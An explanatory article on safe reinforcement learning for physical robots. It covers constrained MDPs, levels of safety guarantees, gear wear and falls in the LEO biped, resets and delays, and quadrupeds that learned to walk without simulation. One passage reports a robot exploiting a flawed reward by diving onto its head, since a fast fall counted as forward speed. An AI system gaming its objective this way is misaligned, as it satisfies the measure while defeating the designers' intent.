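# Safe reinforcement learning on physical robots and the case for transferring knowledge first

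## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and knowledge transfer in robots

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to higher rewards. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play Go at a superhuman level, and robot engineers use it for jobs such as assembly, where friction and contact are hard to describe with equations.

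Simulators made most of the early successes of reinforcement learning possible. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out that a program can try anything in a simulator without real consequences, but the same trial and error in the physical world will sometimes do harm. A robot that learns on its own hardware can damage itself or its surroundings, or injure a person. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that tries to prevent this. To judge any such robot, it helps to ask what knowledge its builders gave it before its first real trial, where that knowledge came from, how many times it failed while learning, and what the claim that it is safe is based on.

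### How a robot arm learns to insert a plug

Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, trained a seven-jointed robot arm to push a USB plug and two other connectors into their sockets. The task is difficult because an error of one millimetre can make the insertion fail consistently, and because the arm must push with some force to overcome friction once the plug is lined up.

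The state is the information the arm has at each moment. In one experiment it was the gripper's position and the vertical force on the gripper; in another it was a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. Up to ten times a second, the arm takes an action, here a small movement of the gripper. In the simplest version, the reward was 1 if the plug made an electrical connection and 0 if it did not. Training changes the policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions.

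The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over an attempt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over many attempts with the policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at step 10 counts for 0.90 and a reward at step 100 for 0.37, so the reward for plugging in counts for more if the arm does it quickly.

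This set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The arm is not given those probabilities, so it has to learn what its actions do by trying them.

Many algorithms, including the two in the plug experiments, keep an estimate called a Q-value. $Q(s,u)$ is the return the arm can expect if it takes action $u$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. The estimates at neighbouring steps have to agree:

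$$Q(s_t,u_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma\max_{u}Q(s_{t+1},u)\right]$$

At the start these numbers are arbitrary. When the plug happens to connect, the algorithm raises the value of the last push. Later updates raise the value of the movement that brought the plug to where that push worked, then of the movement before it, and so on back to the starting position. Because the reward is 0 everywhere else, this process can't begin until the arm has connected the plug at least once.

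The arm learns by exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known. One of the two algorithms, soft actor-critic, picks actions partly at random and adjusts the amount of randomness as it learns. The other, TD3, computes a single preferred action and adds random noise to it. When the plug is slightly misaligned, the random part may be a sideways nudge or a hard shove onto the rim of the socket. Neither algorithm can predict which is harmful before the arm has tried them. The electrical reward doesn't distinguish them afterwards either, because a gentle miss and a shove that cracks the socket both score 0.

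### Why cost is kept apart from reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward when the arm presses too hard discourages force but does not limit it. Schoettler and colleagues used such a penalty in another version of the task, though they added it to aid learning. Leaving aside a further distance term, the arm lost 100 points per metre from the target and 0.1 points per newton of vertical force, so one millimetre of progress offset one newton of force. (Once the plug was in, the sign of the force term flipped and the arm earned points for pressing down.) The reward did not include the force at which the socket breaks, so an arm following it would press 50 newtons harder to get 50 millimetres closer.

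The standard alternative gives unsafe events a number of their own, called cost, and puts a limit on it. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Ray and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d$$

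The cost $c_t$ might be 1 whenever the arm presses with more than 20 newtons and 0 otherwise. The safety budget $d$ is the highest expected cost the designer allows. Many researchers leave $\gamma$ out of the cost sum, so that $d$ limits the average total cost of an attempt. A policy that exceeds the budget is not allowed, however much reward it earns.

Ray and colleagues prefer this form because nobody can work out in advance how safe a given penalty will make the robot. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and the range between can be narrow. In a simulated task reported in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 collected reward but incurred massive costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 kept costs low but never earned any reward.

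Sometimes no penalty weight works. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a small example in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with the requirement that $\sin x \le 0.5$. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, at the limit. Replacing the requirement with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c\,\sin x$ instead. That curve bulges upwards for every positive $c$, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends and never at $\pi/6$. With $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the requirement by a wide margin. With $c$ above 1, it is at $x=0$, which meets the requirement but gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$.

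Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits help accountability, because raising one is a visible change that others can contest, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit met on the training data may be violated on new data.

Somebody still has to write the cost function. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They answer that a robot can learn costs from human data just as it can learn rewards. That seems fair, but the risk of omissions remains. If the plug arm's cost function counts only vertical force, it doesn't penalize sweeping sideways into somebody's hand.

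### Three levels of safety

Researchers do not agree on one meaning of "safe". In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues list several, including never entering a state that people have labelled unsafe and never making a mistake that the robot cannot undo. The second definition fits some robots badly because the desired result can be irreversible, as when a connector locks permanently into place.

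Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) give a more useful scale for robots in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of both control engineering and RL. They write a safety rule as a function $c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)$ that must not rise above zero. Here $k$ is the time step, $j$ the rule's number, $x_k$ the state, $u_k$ the action and $w_k$ a random disturbance. For a socket that can take 20 newtons, the function is the force in newtons minus 20.

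Safety Level III, the strongest, guarantees that the robot keeps the rule:

$$c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0\quad\text{for every step } k \text{ and every rule } j$$

The guarantee that the arm never presses with more than 20 newtons, at any step of any attempt, holds only under the conditions the engineers assumed. If a bent pin produces more friction than they allowed for, the proof no longer applies.

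At Safety Level II the robot keeps the rule with a stated probability:

$$\Pr\left(c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0\right)\ge p^j\quad\text{for every step } k$$

With $p = 0.99$, the arm may have up to a 1% chance of exceeding 20 newtons at each step. If the chance is 1% at every step and breaches are independent, only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of 100-step runs would be free of them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a version that applies to the whole run, in which the robot must stay inside the safe set from beginning to end with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, each run may have at most a 1% chance of containing a breach. A claim that a robot is "99% safe" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the figure refers to a step or a run. Neither version limits how far the force may exceed 20 newtons during a breach.

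Safety Level I only encourages the robot to keep the rule. One way is to let the robot exceed the limit by some amount $\epsilon_j$ and charge it for doing so:

$$c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le \epsilon_j,\quad \epsilon_j\ge 0,\ \text{with a penalty that is zero only if every } \epsilon_j \text{ is zero}$$

The arm may then press with 35 newtons if the insertion is worth the charge for the extra 15. The other way is to limit the expected total:

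$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)\right]\le d_j$$

In this version, the cost should never be negative, since gentle steps could otherwise offset violent ones. Counting only the force above 20 newtons would prevent this.

Apart from the discount, the limit on expected total cost is the same as the CMDP constraint. The standard formal problem of safe RL therefore sits at the weakest of the three levels, because it limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy has cost 0 in 90 attempts out of 100 and cost 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within budget, although one attempt in ten has a cost four times the budget. The same is true of rarer and worse events. If a crushed hand counts as 10,000, a robot arm could crush a hand once in every thousand attempts, do no other harm, and still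 average 10.

Designers can limit a different quantity. Ray and colleagues mention the expected cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. For the policy with ten bad attempts in a hundred, the average cost over the worst tenth is 100, so a limit of 25 would exclude it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the overall budget and also checks each action against a threshold that depends on how much budget and time remain.

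A single robot often mixes levels. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on commands are typically hard, while limits on the state may be soft. The plug arm could have a hard limit on its motor commands and only a penalty on contact force.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

All of these constraints apply to a single policy, but a robot goes through many policies during training. Suppose the arm cracks 40 sockets in its first 500 attempts and none after that. The final policy passes any safety test, even though the training broke 40 sockets and could have injured a technician whose fingers were in the way.

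*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration, which requires every intermediate policy to be safe, from safe RL in general, which requires only the final policy to be safe. Many methods offer only the latter. According to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the approaches that grew out of machine learning guarantee safety only in probability, and only once training has converged. The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but not how a robot should reach one without breaking things on the way. Ray and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the average cost over the entire training period alongside the cost of the final policy. The arm that cracked 40 sockets in 2,000 attempts would then show a rate of 2%, while a test of the finished policy would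 show zero.

Training can also be safe but produce an unsafe policy. A supervisor with a stop button may prevent every accident during training, but the learned policy may still be dangerous without her. If a robot keeps learning while it works, its training never ends, so any safety it has must be safety during learning.

Safety during learning is difficult partly because a robot's current state can be safe even when it can no longer avoid an unsafe one. For example, a gripper moving down fast one millimetre above a socket has no force on it and has broken no rule, but it may already be too late to brake. To stay safe, the robot has to reject the action that led there, some steps earlier, and it can do that only if it can roughly predict the effects of its actions.

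### Knowledge from elsewhere

That idea has to come from somewhere. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can derive only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. They split the robot's true behaviour into a part that engineers know beforehand and a part that the robot must learn from data:

$$x_{k+1}=\bar{f}_k(x_k,u_k)+\hat{f}_k(x_k,u_k,w_k)$$

For the plug arm, $\bar f$ would contain the arm's geometry and weight, and $\hat f$ would contain the friction of this particular socket. Methods in the survey typically reach Level II or III if they start from a model of the robot, and usually stay at Level I if they don't.

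Knowledge transfer means using what somebody or something learned or established in one setting in a different one. The term is broad here and covers an equation in a textbook as well as a trained neural network. For a robot the knowledge has five main sources:

- In a simulator, the arm can practise on a virtual socket, where a broken part costs nothing, before its policy moves to the real one.
- An engineer's model of the arm and its contact forces lets a program calculate what a movement would do before the arm makes it.
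- A cautious policy can take over when things look dangerous, as in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), where the robot has a safety policy trained beforehand and a learned estimate that decides when to switch to it.
- Earlier tasks can supply rules that still apply to new ones; Ray and colleagues expect that a learned cost for striking a person would remain relevant whatever the robot is building.
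- Human demonstrations show the robot what a successful insertion looks like, for example when a person steers the arm with a joystick.

Whether a robot must have any of this before it starts is a matter of dispute. Having it does not settle the question of safety either, and the plug experiments make it easy to see why. In one version Schoettler and colleagues gave the arm a simple hand-designed controller $\pi_{H}$, which moves the gripper towards the socket in proportion to the distance that remains. It corrects sideways errors more strongly than it moves down, so the plug tends to be centred before it arrives. RL then learned a correction $\pi_\theta$, and the arm carried out the sum of the two:

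$$u_t=\pi_{H}(s_t)+\pi_{\theta}(s_t)$$

Adding a learned correction to the controller's output gives the arm a sensible starting point, which is meant to speed up training and reduce unsafe exploration. But the correction can outweigh the controller, and the sum has no force limit, so the arm can still press too hard.

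## What trial and error does to a robot: the walking robot LEO

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error can damage itself, because it falls and because its motors wear out their gears. LEO is a two-legged robot with seven joints at Delft University of Technology. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) report in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* that LEO's gearboxes last only five minutes if it learns to walk without help. LEO did learn to walk in an earlier Delft project, but it started by observing a controller that engineers had programmed, then used RL to improve on what it had observed.

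Koryakovskiy and colleagues studied whether a different way of exploring would do less damage. They ran all their experiments in a simulator because repeated trials would have kept damaging the real LEO. Their hardware evidence comes from older Delft theses. One of these is the source of the five-minute figure and also reports that a real motor of LEO's type lasts longer when the control signal changes in small steps.

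### Gear fatigue and falls

Two meshing gears have a small gap between their teeth, called backlash. While the motor pushes in one direction, the teeth stay in contact on one side. When the torque (the turning force) reverses, the teeth cross the gap and strike each other on the other side. The last gear in each of LEO's gearboxes is aluminium, and every strike uses up some of its life. Koryakovskiy and colleagues add these strikes up as fatigue:

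$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{45\,N_i}$$

$K$ is the number of strikes, $N_i$ is the number of reversals a tooth can survive at the torque of strike $i$, and 45 is the number of teeth that share the load. If a tooth survives 1,000 reversals at some torque, the gear fails after 45,000. The gear is worn out when $J$ reaches 1, so a training run with $J=79$ would use up about 79 gears.

The second kind of damage is falls, which the study simply counts. The fatigue figure leaves out whatever a fall does to the gears.

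### Why random actions reverse the gears

About 30 times a second, the simulated LEO chooses a voltage for each motor from seven values between −10.7 and +10.7 volts, 3.57 volts apart. It learns with SARSA, an algorithm that keeps a Q-value for each choice. Such algorithms usually explore with a method called ε-greedy, in which the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value except for a small fraction of the time, ε (here 5%), when it picks any action at random.

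Each random pick ignores the one before it. Suppose a motor is running on a steady positive voltage. The robot makes about 90 random picks a minute, and three of the seven voltages are negative, so about 39 picks a minute reverse the voltage. On the next step the voltage usually jumps back. That makes nearly 80 reversals a minute from the noise alone. (This is a rough count, because the torque also depends on how fast the joint is turning.)

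Time-correlated noise changes gradually instead. The version in the study is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) process:

$$n_k=n_{k-1}+\theta(\mu-n_{k-1})+\sigma g_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the noise at step $k$, and $g_k$ is a fresh random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot multiplies $n_k$ by 10.7 volts and adds the result to the voltage with the highest Q-value. With the study's settings ($\mu=0$, $\theta=0.001$, $\sigma=0.02$), the noise typically changes by only 0.2 volts from one step to the next, so it rarely flips the voltage by itself. But it can reach several volts, and it fades slowly, over about 1,000 steps or half a minute. The noise may therefore push a motor in the same direction for many seconds.

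### What nine strategies cost

The study compared nine strategies, including one called PADA, short for "previous action-dependent action", which allows only voltages close to the last one. These are the averages over 50 simulated runs, in which return is the undiscounted sum of rewards for fast, energy-efficient walking:

| Strategy | How the robot picks the next voltage | Fatigue (gears used up) | Falls | Return |
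|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Highest Q-value | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | Greedy, but random 5% of the time | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| ε-OU | Greedy, with OU noise 5% of the time | 63 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| ε-PADA | Greedy, but 5% of the time a random voltage within one level of the last | 55 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
| AC-OU | Greedy, but 5% of the time the last voltage plus noise | 50 | 2,348 | 1,951 |
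| OU | Greedy, with OU noise all the time | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| PADA | Always within one level of the last voltage | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | Always within two levels of the last voltage | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU-PADA | Best voltage within one level of the last, plus OU noise | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

Random noise causes the smaller part of the gear fatigue. The greedy strategy adds no noise and still uses up 69 gears, which is within the margin of error of ε-greedy's 79. Most of the reversals must come from the learned policy, because the voltage it selects jumps as the robot moves and as the Q-values change. That explains why ε-PADA, which smooths only the random actions, helps so little, while PADA, which smooths every action, cuts fatigue to about a fortieth of ε-greedy's.

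PADA is gentle on the gears, but it slows the robot's reactions. The robot needs six steps, or 0.2 seconds, to go from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot about to fall may need to react faster. The results for PADA-2, which doubles the permitted voltage change, support this explanation. Falls dropped by about 40%, while fatigue rose from 1.9 gears to 4.9. None of the nine strategies was best on both kinds of damage.

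OU noise produced by far the highest return but also by far the most falls, 15,919, about eight times as many as the greedy strategy. This is probably because a push lasting many seconds takes the robot into movements that a brief twitch would never reach. Some of those movements are good gaits, but many end in a fall. Anyone comparing the strategies only by return would choose OU noise without seeing how often the robot fell.

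The paper's abstract slightly overstates the results for one of the new methods. It states that a strategy with time-correlated noise beat ε-greedy on fatigue, falls and return. Only ε-PADA has better averages than ε-greedy on all three, and their margins of error overlap for fatigue and return. The reduction in falls is solid for both ε-PADA (about 30%) and ε-OU (about 40%).

For a robot with weak gears, Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend one of the three strategies that limit every change of voltage. For a robot that breaks when it falls, they recommend greedy, ε-PADA, ε-OU or AC-OU. They don't measure falls and gear damage on a common scale, so the table can't show which strategy does the least damage overall. The table also leaves out some kinds of damage. In a small comparison of five runs each, LEO's foot was moving faster just before it hit the ground when the robot had trained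 with OU (0.87 metres per second) than with ε-greedy (0.66), which presumably means harder impacts with OU.

The strategies also give very little assurance of safety. PADA never changes the voltage by more than one level per step, but this does not limit the number of falls. Even with the most careful strategy, the robot fell nearly 2,000 times. Koryakovskiy and colleagues conclude that the robot would have to learn faster to reduce both kinds of damage.

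Experience with real robots supports much of this. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, Ibarz and colleagues (2021) report that noise drawn independently at each step makes robots jerk, which can damage gearboxes and motors. They smoothed the motion with time-correlated noise or filters. In *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, Raffin (2025) made the noise depend on the robot's state instead. This let a real robot learn without that wear, but Raffin also found a trade-off between smoothness and performance.

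### The number of trials

Wear and falls would matter less if a robot needed only a few attempts. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists learning from limited samples among nine obstacles to using RL outside the laboratory. The others include delays and safety constraints that the system should never, or only rarely, violate. The paper also notes that without a simulator, all exploration has to happen on the real system.

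Suppose a robot needs 10 million actions to learn to walk and takes 50 a second. It would have to walk for 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. If it falls once every 10 seconds, it falls 20,000 times, and if somebody needs 30 seconds to stand it up each time, the falls add another 167 hours. In a simulator, 4,096 virtual robots can share the work, so each needs only about 2,440 actions. This takes 49 seconds even if the simulator runs no faster than real time.

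The assumption about falls is crude, because a robot falls less often as it improves. Ten million actions is a reasonable figure, though. Ibarz and colleagues write that deep RL (RL with neural networks) often needs tens of millions of samples to learn a useful gait, although more efficient algorithms have taught a real quadruped to walk with about two hours of data.

One robot arm needed more than 500,000 real grasps to learn to grasp objects reliably. A later system, trained only in simulation, succeeded 70% of the time. After 5,000 real grasps it succeeded 91% of the time, which matched the earlier result with about a hundredth of the real attempts. This is good evidence that transferred knowledge reduces exposure to accidents, but it doesn't show that any single attempt was safer.

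### Resets and supervision

A simulator can instantly return a robot to the start after a failed attempt, but on hardware a person usually has to do it. Ibarz and colleagues describe a walking experiment in which people carried the robot back whenever it reached the end of a five-metre track. In another experiment, a person returned a puck to a robot learning to hit it with a hockey stick. Both experiments stopped when the people doing the resets began to get back pain, after a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials.

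Some tasks are hard to reset between attempts. A robot learning to screw a cap onto a bottle needs somebody to unscrew it, or has to learn to unscrew it as well, and a robot learning to cut paper needs new paper.

Engineers can sometimes design a robot and its task so that it needs less human help during training. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot for learning on hardware. Its task was to walk back and forth across a circle, so nobody had to carry it to the start, and its legs could move far enough for it to keep walking on its back if it flipped over. The robot still sometimes got tangled in its power and data cables during the 80-minute trials, and the experimenter had to pause the run, free it and put it back inside the circle.

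*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a second robot to protect a humanoid while it learns, detect failures and reset it automatically. The set-up can't yet handle full-scale humanoids, which most need protection from a fall, because they are too heavy for it.

Supervision limits training even when nothing breaks. Ibarz and colleagues note that in most experiments one person watched one robot, ready to stop it. They later ran seven grasping robots around the clock with a single operator, but hadn't expected the ceiling lights to switch off automatically at night, which spoiled some camera images. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call the need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck", because people tire, react late and cost money.

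*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can learn without a supervisor under the right conditions. The robot uses three motors to push the joystick of an Atari console while a camera watches the screen. It learned six games over about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. However, the robot stays in one place, and the worst outcome in the game is a lost point.

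### Wear that changes the robot

Wear during training physically alters the robot, which changes the probabilities that a Markov decision process treats as fixed. Lupu and colleagues' robot wore holes in its feet. It also ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction under it. One of its legs broke during a trial, and the team repaired it within 10 minutes because they could 3D-print the parts. A larger robot would probably have taken longer to repair.

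Small changes in hardware can make a learned policy perform worse. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on a gripper's fingers lowered a grasping policy's success by 5% in as few as 800 grasps. They add that in extreme cases a learned gait stops working after a few weeks. Javed and colleagues trained policies on one joystick robot and tested them on a second robot of the same design, where they scored lower in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but just missed it.

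Heat also changes what a robot can do, and simulators often leave it out. In *FALCON* (2025), a humanoid carried more than 3 kilograms per arm in simulation, but on the real robot the motors, especially those in the wrists, overheated quickly and limited the load to about 2 kilograms. Similarly, the knee motors in the cheaper version of Lupu and colleagues' robot can sustain a torque of only 0.28 newton-metres, while walking needs about 0.54.

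These findings are a reason not to rely on transferred knowledge alone, since a policy learned in a simulator, or even on a twin robot, fits a slightly different machine. In the two games Javed and colleagues tried, performance improved when the policies kept learning on the second robot. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) describes a harsher test. Halfway through training, the researchers used a bolt cutter to buckle or break half of the robot's actuators (the parts that move it), and it still learned to balance almost as well as an undamaged one. Continued learning can therefore compensate for damage, at least in a soft robot on a balancing task, but it also means the robot keeps exploring, with the risks that involves.

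### Delays

A real robot keeps moving while its computer decides what to do, so the state that prompted an action is out of date by the time the action takes effect. Javed and colleagues' joystick robot takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to an image on the screen, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. A foot moving at 0.87 metres per second, as LEO's did after OU training, would travel 14 centimetres in those 165 milliseconds.

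Cheap motors add their own delay. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026), a motor takes 76 milliseconds to reach a commanded position. At 50 commands a second, three more commands would arrive in that time.

Delay can stop learning altogether. Ibarz and colleagues tested two algorithms in simulation, including the soft actor-critic algorithm from the plug experiments. Both learned well without delay but failed when the delay increased. They found that the simplest remedy was to give the policy a short history of recent observations and actions, so it can account for actions already under way.

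### Harm to objects and people

Javed and colleagues' robot wore out its joystick, an ordinary commercial model that people use for years, because the motors' factory settings made them jerk. The researchers smoothed the motion, then added what they call a reflex, which stops a motor where it is and makes it go limp for a thousandth of a second if it draws more than 1.2 amps. The robots then ran for weeks without significant wear. Engineers worked out the danger, chose the threshold and programmed the response, with no part played by the learning algorithm.

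Ibarz and colleagues protected their grasping robots in a similar way. Before the arm moved, a program checked the proposed action against a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings, and rejected any movement outside the space above the bin. This check works well for anything included in the model.

Keeping people safe is harder, and these experiments provide little evidence about it. The harm to people that Ibarz and colleagues describe is the back pain from resets. This is only partly reassuring, because the robots were small, worked over a bin, or had an operator ready to stop them. The geometric model doesn't include a hand that reaches into the bin, so the program would let the arm move towards it. The arm's force sensor could stop the arm only after it had hit the hand.

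## Must a robot know something before it starts? A quadruped that learned to walk from scratch

Many roboticists think that a robot should have knowledge from elsewhere before its first real trial. The argument has four steps:

1. A robot that learns by reinforcement finds out that an action is bad by taking it.
2. On a physical robot, some bad actions are costly or impossible to undo.
3. A robot that starts from ignorance needs many trials, so it takes many bad actions.
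4. Therefore the robot needs knowledge from elsewhere before it starts.

The conclusion can be read as a strict claim or a practical one. The strict claim is that nobody can guarantee the safety of a robot that starts with no knowledge, and a short logical proof settles it. The practical claim is that learning without transferred knowledge takes too long and breaks too much. Whether this is true depends on the robot, the task and the algorithm, so it has to be tested by experiment.

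### Two buttons

Suppose a robot arm has to press one of two buttons, A or B. In world 1, button A breaks the arm and B is harmless. In world 2, it is the other way round. The buttons look the same in both worlds, and the arm has never pressed either.

Let $p$ be the probability that the arm's algorithm presses A first. The arm has sensed nothing that differs between the two worlds, so $p$ is the same in both:

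$$\Pr(\text{arm breaks in world 1})=p,\qquad \Pr(\text{arm breaks in world 2})=1-p$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An algorithm that always presses A is certain to break the arm in world 1. Tossing a coin gives a risk of 1/2 in each world, and no algorithm can do better in both. With ten buttons of which only one is safe, the same reasoning shows that in some world the arm breaks with probability at least 9/10. On the three-level scale from Brunke and colleagues' survey, this rules out Level III, and Level II for any probability above one half.

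Even to leave both buttons alone for safety, the arm would already need to know that doing nothing is safe, and somebody would have to supply that knowledge. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a walking robot that switches off its motors in mid-stride falls over. A camera that shows one button is red helps only if the arm already knows what red means.

The proof covers only the worse of the two worlds, but a robot that weighs both by their probability also needs prior knowledge. If A is the dangerous button in 999 out of 1,000 plausible worlds, it is sensible to have the arm press B and accept a small risk, but that choice depends on having the figure in advance.

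The strict claim is therefore correct, but it requires very little prior knowledge. A single fact, such as "B is harmless", is enough to make the arm perfectly safe. That fact need not come from a simulator or an earlier task, and an engineer who limits how far a joint can turn has already supplied this kind of knowledge. The proof doesn't use premise 3, since one press is enough to break the arm, but it does require the damage to be irreversible. If the wrong button only gave the arm a harmless jolt, the arm would learn from one press which button to avoid.

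### The practical claim

Most roboticists who argue for transfer are making the practical claim. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot without prior knowledge would probably learn slowly and dangerously on real hardware. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the number of trials as the reason training directly on a robot is impractical. Raffin agrees that starting from scratch is often impractical and unsafe, but instead of having the robot practice in a simulator, he gives it engineers' knowledge, such as a controller that already does part of the job, and trains it on the hardware. All three make these remarks to introduce their own methods and don't present them as experimental results.

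Laura Smith, a roboticist at Berkeley, and her colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation before letting it learn outdoors, because untrained policies can be dangerous on a physical robot (Smith, Kew et al., 2021, *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*). They wanted it to pace like a dog and step sideways, both naturally unstable movements, and found simulated practice crucial. A year later, Smith and two colleagues trained the same model of robot to walk without simulated practice.

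### Learning to walk in 20 minutes

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a quadruped with three motors in each leg. The policy set a target angle for each of the 12 joints 20 times a second, and a laptop updated the policy between actions.

The algorithm, DroQ, is a variant of soft actor-critic, which was also used in the plug experiments. Standard soft actor-critic updates its Q-value network once for every action the robot takes. DroQ updates it 20 times using stored experience, so the robot needs less new experience. With such heavy reuse, the network tends to fit its own errors and overestimate how good some actions are. DroQ counteracts this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network. In simulation, soft actor-critic with 20 updates and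 neither of these additions needed about 30,000 actions to reach the target speed. Several corrections reduced that number, so Smith and colleagues don't credit their result to any one of them.

Each run began with about a minute of random actions. On flat ground, the robot then shuffled slowly backwards. After 5 minutes it could inch forward, and after 10 it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance. After 15 minutes it moved more cautiously and stayed upright. It needed fewer than 20,000 actions, or about 17 minutes of data, and the whole session took about 20 minutes.

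Smith and colleagues repeated the run four times on flat ground covered with foam tiles, and the robot learned to walk each time. It also learned on a memory foam mattress, a lawn, a sloping hiking trail and a layer of bark about a foot deep, where it had to kick its front legs free. Learning took roughly 20 minutes on each surface.

This is far less experience than the practical claim suggests a robot needs. Smith and colleagues compare it with an earlier A1 controller that other researchers trained in simulation with 1.2 billion actions, 60,000 times as many. But that controller could handle many kinds of terrain without further training, while each of these runs produced a policy for one surface.

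The paper reports the robot's speed throughout training but not how often it fell. The robot did fall, and more often on flat ground than on the mattress. The number of falls matters because the practical claim is about damage as well as time.

### What the engineers supplied

The walking policy started from random numbers, but the robot around it was full of engineers' knowledge:

- **Joint controller.** The policy never sets motor torques directly. A standard controller turns each target angle into a torque:

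$$\tau=K_p(q^{*}-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the joint's target angle, $q$ its actual angle and $\dot q$ its speed. $K_p$ sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and $K_d$ sets how strongly it resists fast movement. Smith and colleagues chose $K_d=10$ in simulation, where the robot was unstable with $K_d=1$ and never reached the target speed with $K_d=20$. They also limited how far each leg's target angles could differ from the starting pose, to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) for one angle and 0.4 (about 23 degrees) for the other two. Without these limits, the simulated robot made no progress. The starting pose that worked in simulation led to more failures on the real robot, so the team changed it to one with more sharply bent knees. The robot earned points for moving forward near a target speed and lost points for turning. In an early version it learned to dive onto its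 head, because speed was measured from the robot's own point of view and a fast fall counted as forward speed. The team then measured speed along the ground instead. After a fall, a second policy stood the robot up. Smith and her colleagues had trained this policy in the 2021 project by dropping a simulated robot from about half a metre at random angles, and it worked on the real robot without further training.

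The team also gave the robot a protective shell.

Smith and colleagues list zero hours of simulation for their method in a comparison with earlier work. That is correct for the walking policy's training data, but the reset policy had learned entirely in simulation, and the team had used a simulator to choose the joint controller's settings and the algorithm. The 20 minutes also exclude the team's earlier trial and error on the real robot, through which they discovered the diving problem and the better starting pose.

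The experiment does not guarantee the robot's safety. The hard range limit on joint commands applies whatever the policy has learned, but the robot can still topple with every joint inside its range. An attempt ends when the body tilts more than 30 degrees, and by then the robot is probably already falling. Falls do little harm because the robot is small, has a shell, and lands on foam or grass.

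### DayDreamer: no simulator and no reset policy

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) removed more of the prior knowledge. They placed an A1 on its back and trained it without a simulator or a reset policy. It learned to roll over in 5 minutes, could stand some 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. The researchers then pushed it with a pole, and in 10 more minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

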